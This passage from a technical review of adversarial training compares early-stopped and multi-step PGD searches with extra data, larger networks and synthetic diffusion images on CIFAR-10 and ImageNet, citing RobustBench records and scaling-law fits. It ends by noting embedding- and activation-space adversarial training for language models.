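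c can be low even when the search has failed. It also approaches zero when the gradient vanishes, as it does for an overconfident network, and it is zero at any local maximum. Researchers have still used the test to look for gradient masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated testing system, reports that the test flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to have masked gradients. Twelve cases are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, and the result does not show how often the test would flag a network without masked gradients.

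*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* found that c tracked the strength of a perturbation more consistently than the loss did. Well-converged perturbations improved robustness late in training but not early. The paper therefore proposes a schedule that accepts poorly converged perturbations, which have a large c, at first and lowers the threshold on c as training goes on. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this schedule made a wide residual network significantly more robust than the constant search of Mądry and colleagues did.

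The suggested explanation, still a conjecture, is that very hard pictures stop a new network from learning useful features or push it towards needlessly complicated ones. The smallest MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues fit this explanation, since they could learn to classify clean digits but learned nothing useful under PGD training.

Friendly adversarial training, from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), uses a simpler stopping rule. It follows the usual PGD steps but stops at the first one that makes the network misclassify the picture, or a few steps later. The shortened search still finds a mistake for the network to learn from. It also saves passes through the network on pictures that are easy to attack, provided the code removes finished pictures from the batch.

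On RobustBench, a 34-layer wide network trained with a search that stops early has 53.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and 84.5% on clean images. A network with the same architecture trained with TRADES has 53.1% and 84.9% at almost the same perturbation budget. The two entries differ in more than the search, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of stopping early, but it does show that a network can match a strong baseline without training on the worst perturbation its search could find.

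### Spending the computation elsewhere

The experiments of Gowal and colleagues allow a rough comparison between a longer search and other changes to training. Each row below changes one aspect of their ten-step, 200-epoch baseline. The computation figures are estimates based on the number of passes, the number of images and the network size.

| Change | Computation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
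| None | 1 | 50.8% |
| 16 search steps | 1.5 | 51.3% |
| Training budget of 9.6/255 | 1 | 51.8% |
| Weight averaging | About 1 | 52.2% |
| Five times as many weights | About 5 | 52.9% |
| Twice as many epochs | 2 | 50.2% |
| 500,000 extra pictures | 1 | 57.4% |

Slightly enlarging the perturbation budget used in training improved robustness twice as much as adding six search steps, and took no extra computation. Training for longer lowered robustness because of robust overfitting. For the same computation, deeper networks were more robust than wider ones. Of two large networks that each took about five hours to train, the deeper one scored about a point higher.

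Extra images had by far the largest effect. The last row processes the same total number of images as the baseline, but many of them are new, so the gain does not come from more computation. With extra images, doubling the number of epochs raised robust accuracy further, to 58.4%, but doubling it again lowered the accuracy to 57.0%. The extra images have to resemble the original classes. In another comparison, one million extra images gave slightly less robustness than 500,000 because the larger set included less relevant ones.

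Extra training images can also make up for a weak search. With them, the two-step network reached 53.9%, while the 16-step network reached 51.3% without them and needed about three times as many passes to train. Gowal and colleagues reached 65.9% under AutoAttack by combining extra images with a 70-layer network, TRADES, weight averaging and SiLU. The same combination without extra images reached 57.2%.

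### Scaling up on CIFAR-10

Later work replaced collected images with synthetic ones from generative models. The next table arranges RobustBench entries from three papers by network and training data. The last column shows networks trained with images from better diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

| Network | 1 million images | 100 million images | Better diffusion models |
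|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 56.7% | 58.5% | – |
| 28 layers, wide | 60.7% | 63.4% | 67.3% (20 million) |
| 70 layers, wide | 64.2% | 66.1% | 70.7% (50 million) |

Using a hundred times as many images adds about two to three points, and moving from the smallest network to the largest adds almost eight. Better images seem to matter more than more images, since 20 million from the newer models gave the 28-layer network four points more than 100 million from the older ones. The three papers used somewhat different training methods, so comparisons along a row are less certain than those down a column.

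Bartoldson and colleagues studied this kind of scaling systematically. They trained eight wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted the loss with

L(N, D) = A/Nʳ + B/Dˢ + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with both unlimited. B and E depend on image quality, so poor images limit what a larger dataset can achieve and raise the floor itself.

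A related fit gives the best way to divide extra computation between network size and dataset size. With ten times the computation and images from one of the best generators, the network should be 3.6 times as large and the dataset 2.7 times as large. With the worst images, the network should be 5.4 times as large and the dataset only 1.9 times, because adding low-quality data helps less. Bartoldson and colleagues used these fits to match the previous record with 20% less training computation. Their largest run used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack.

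The fitted curves level off near 90%, close to people's accuracy on the same attacked pictures. Matching human performance would take an estimated 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many as the record run. This estimate extrapolates very far from networks with at most a few hundred million weights, but even if it is off by a factor of a thousand, scaling the current method would be impractical.

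Every run in the study used a ten-step search, so the scaling laws do not show whether a shorter search would use computation better. If a ten-step iteration takes 9 times as much computation as an ordinary one, a one-step iteration should take about 1.8 times as much, a fifth of the ten-step figure. Under the division above, the saved computation would allow a network 2.5 times as large and twice as many images. It is uncertain whether this would make up for the weaker search, especially because a one-step method has more time to collapse in a long run.

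The record still stood in 2026. In a copy of the RobustBench leaderboard from 2 April, the largest network of Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first at 8/255, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The second-place entry scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks the work of Bartoldson and colleagues first. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) counts 98 robust models on this leaderboard, none published after 2024.

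The leader is 23 points above the best multi-step result in the FastAT Benchmark. On CIFAR-100, the leader in a 3 April copy of RobustBench scores 42.66%, compared with 26.9% for PGD with averaging in the FastAT Benchmark. That leader was trained on 50 million synthetic images. Pan and Yao warn that such large synthetic datasets may resemble the test pictures closely enough to inflate robustness scores. Some of the advantage from data may therefore not carry over to new pictures, but the choice of search would matter as much only if almost all of that advantage were an artefact.

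### Larger pictures, transformers and language models

A ten-step search takes much more computation on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. One epoch requires about 14 million passes, counting each picture separately, which is 26 times as many, and each picture has 49 times as many input values. Short searches have done well on ImageNet at the smaller budget of 4/255, both in LLR's two-step training and in one-step experiments by Xie and colleagues. In those one-step experiments, a smoother activation function helped far more than a second search step.

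Methods that save time on small images do not always save time on larger ones. GradAlign takes less time than PGD with averaging on CIFAR-10 but 26% more on Tiny-ImageNet, where it is also less robust. N-FGSM takes 28% of the time of PGD with averaging on CIFAR-10 and 29% on Tiny-ImageNet.

Vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches, have not overtaken convolutional networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Three sizes of the XCiT transformer have 56.1%, 57.3% and 57.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 62.8% for the 28-layer convolutional network of Gowal and colleagues, also with extra data. These entries do not compare different searches, so they do not show whether transformers benefit more than convolutional networks from additional steps.

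Language models need a different kind of budget, because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 8/255. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) instead perturbs the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text inside the model. It limits the perturbation in the Euclidean norm, relative to the typical size of an embedding, and searches with ten gradient steps. The usual CIFAR-10 search takes the same number of steps, and testing large numbers of alternative wordings at every step would take far more computation. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) applies Euclidean-bounded perturbations to the model's internal activations. A perturbed embedding need not correspond to any real text, so the worst case within the budget may be an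 input that no user could type.
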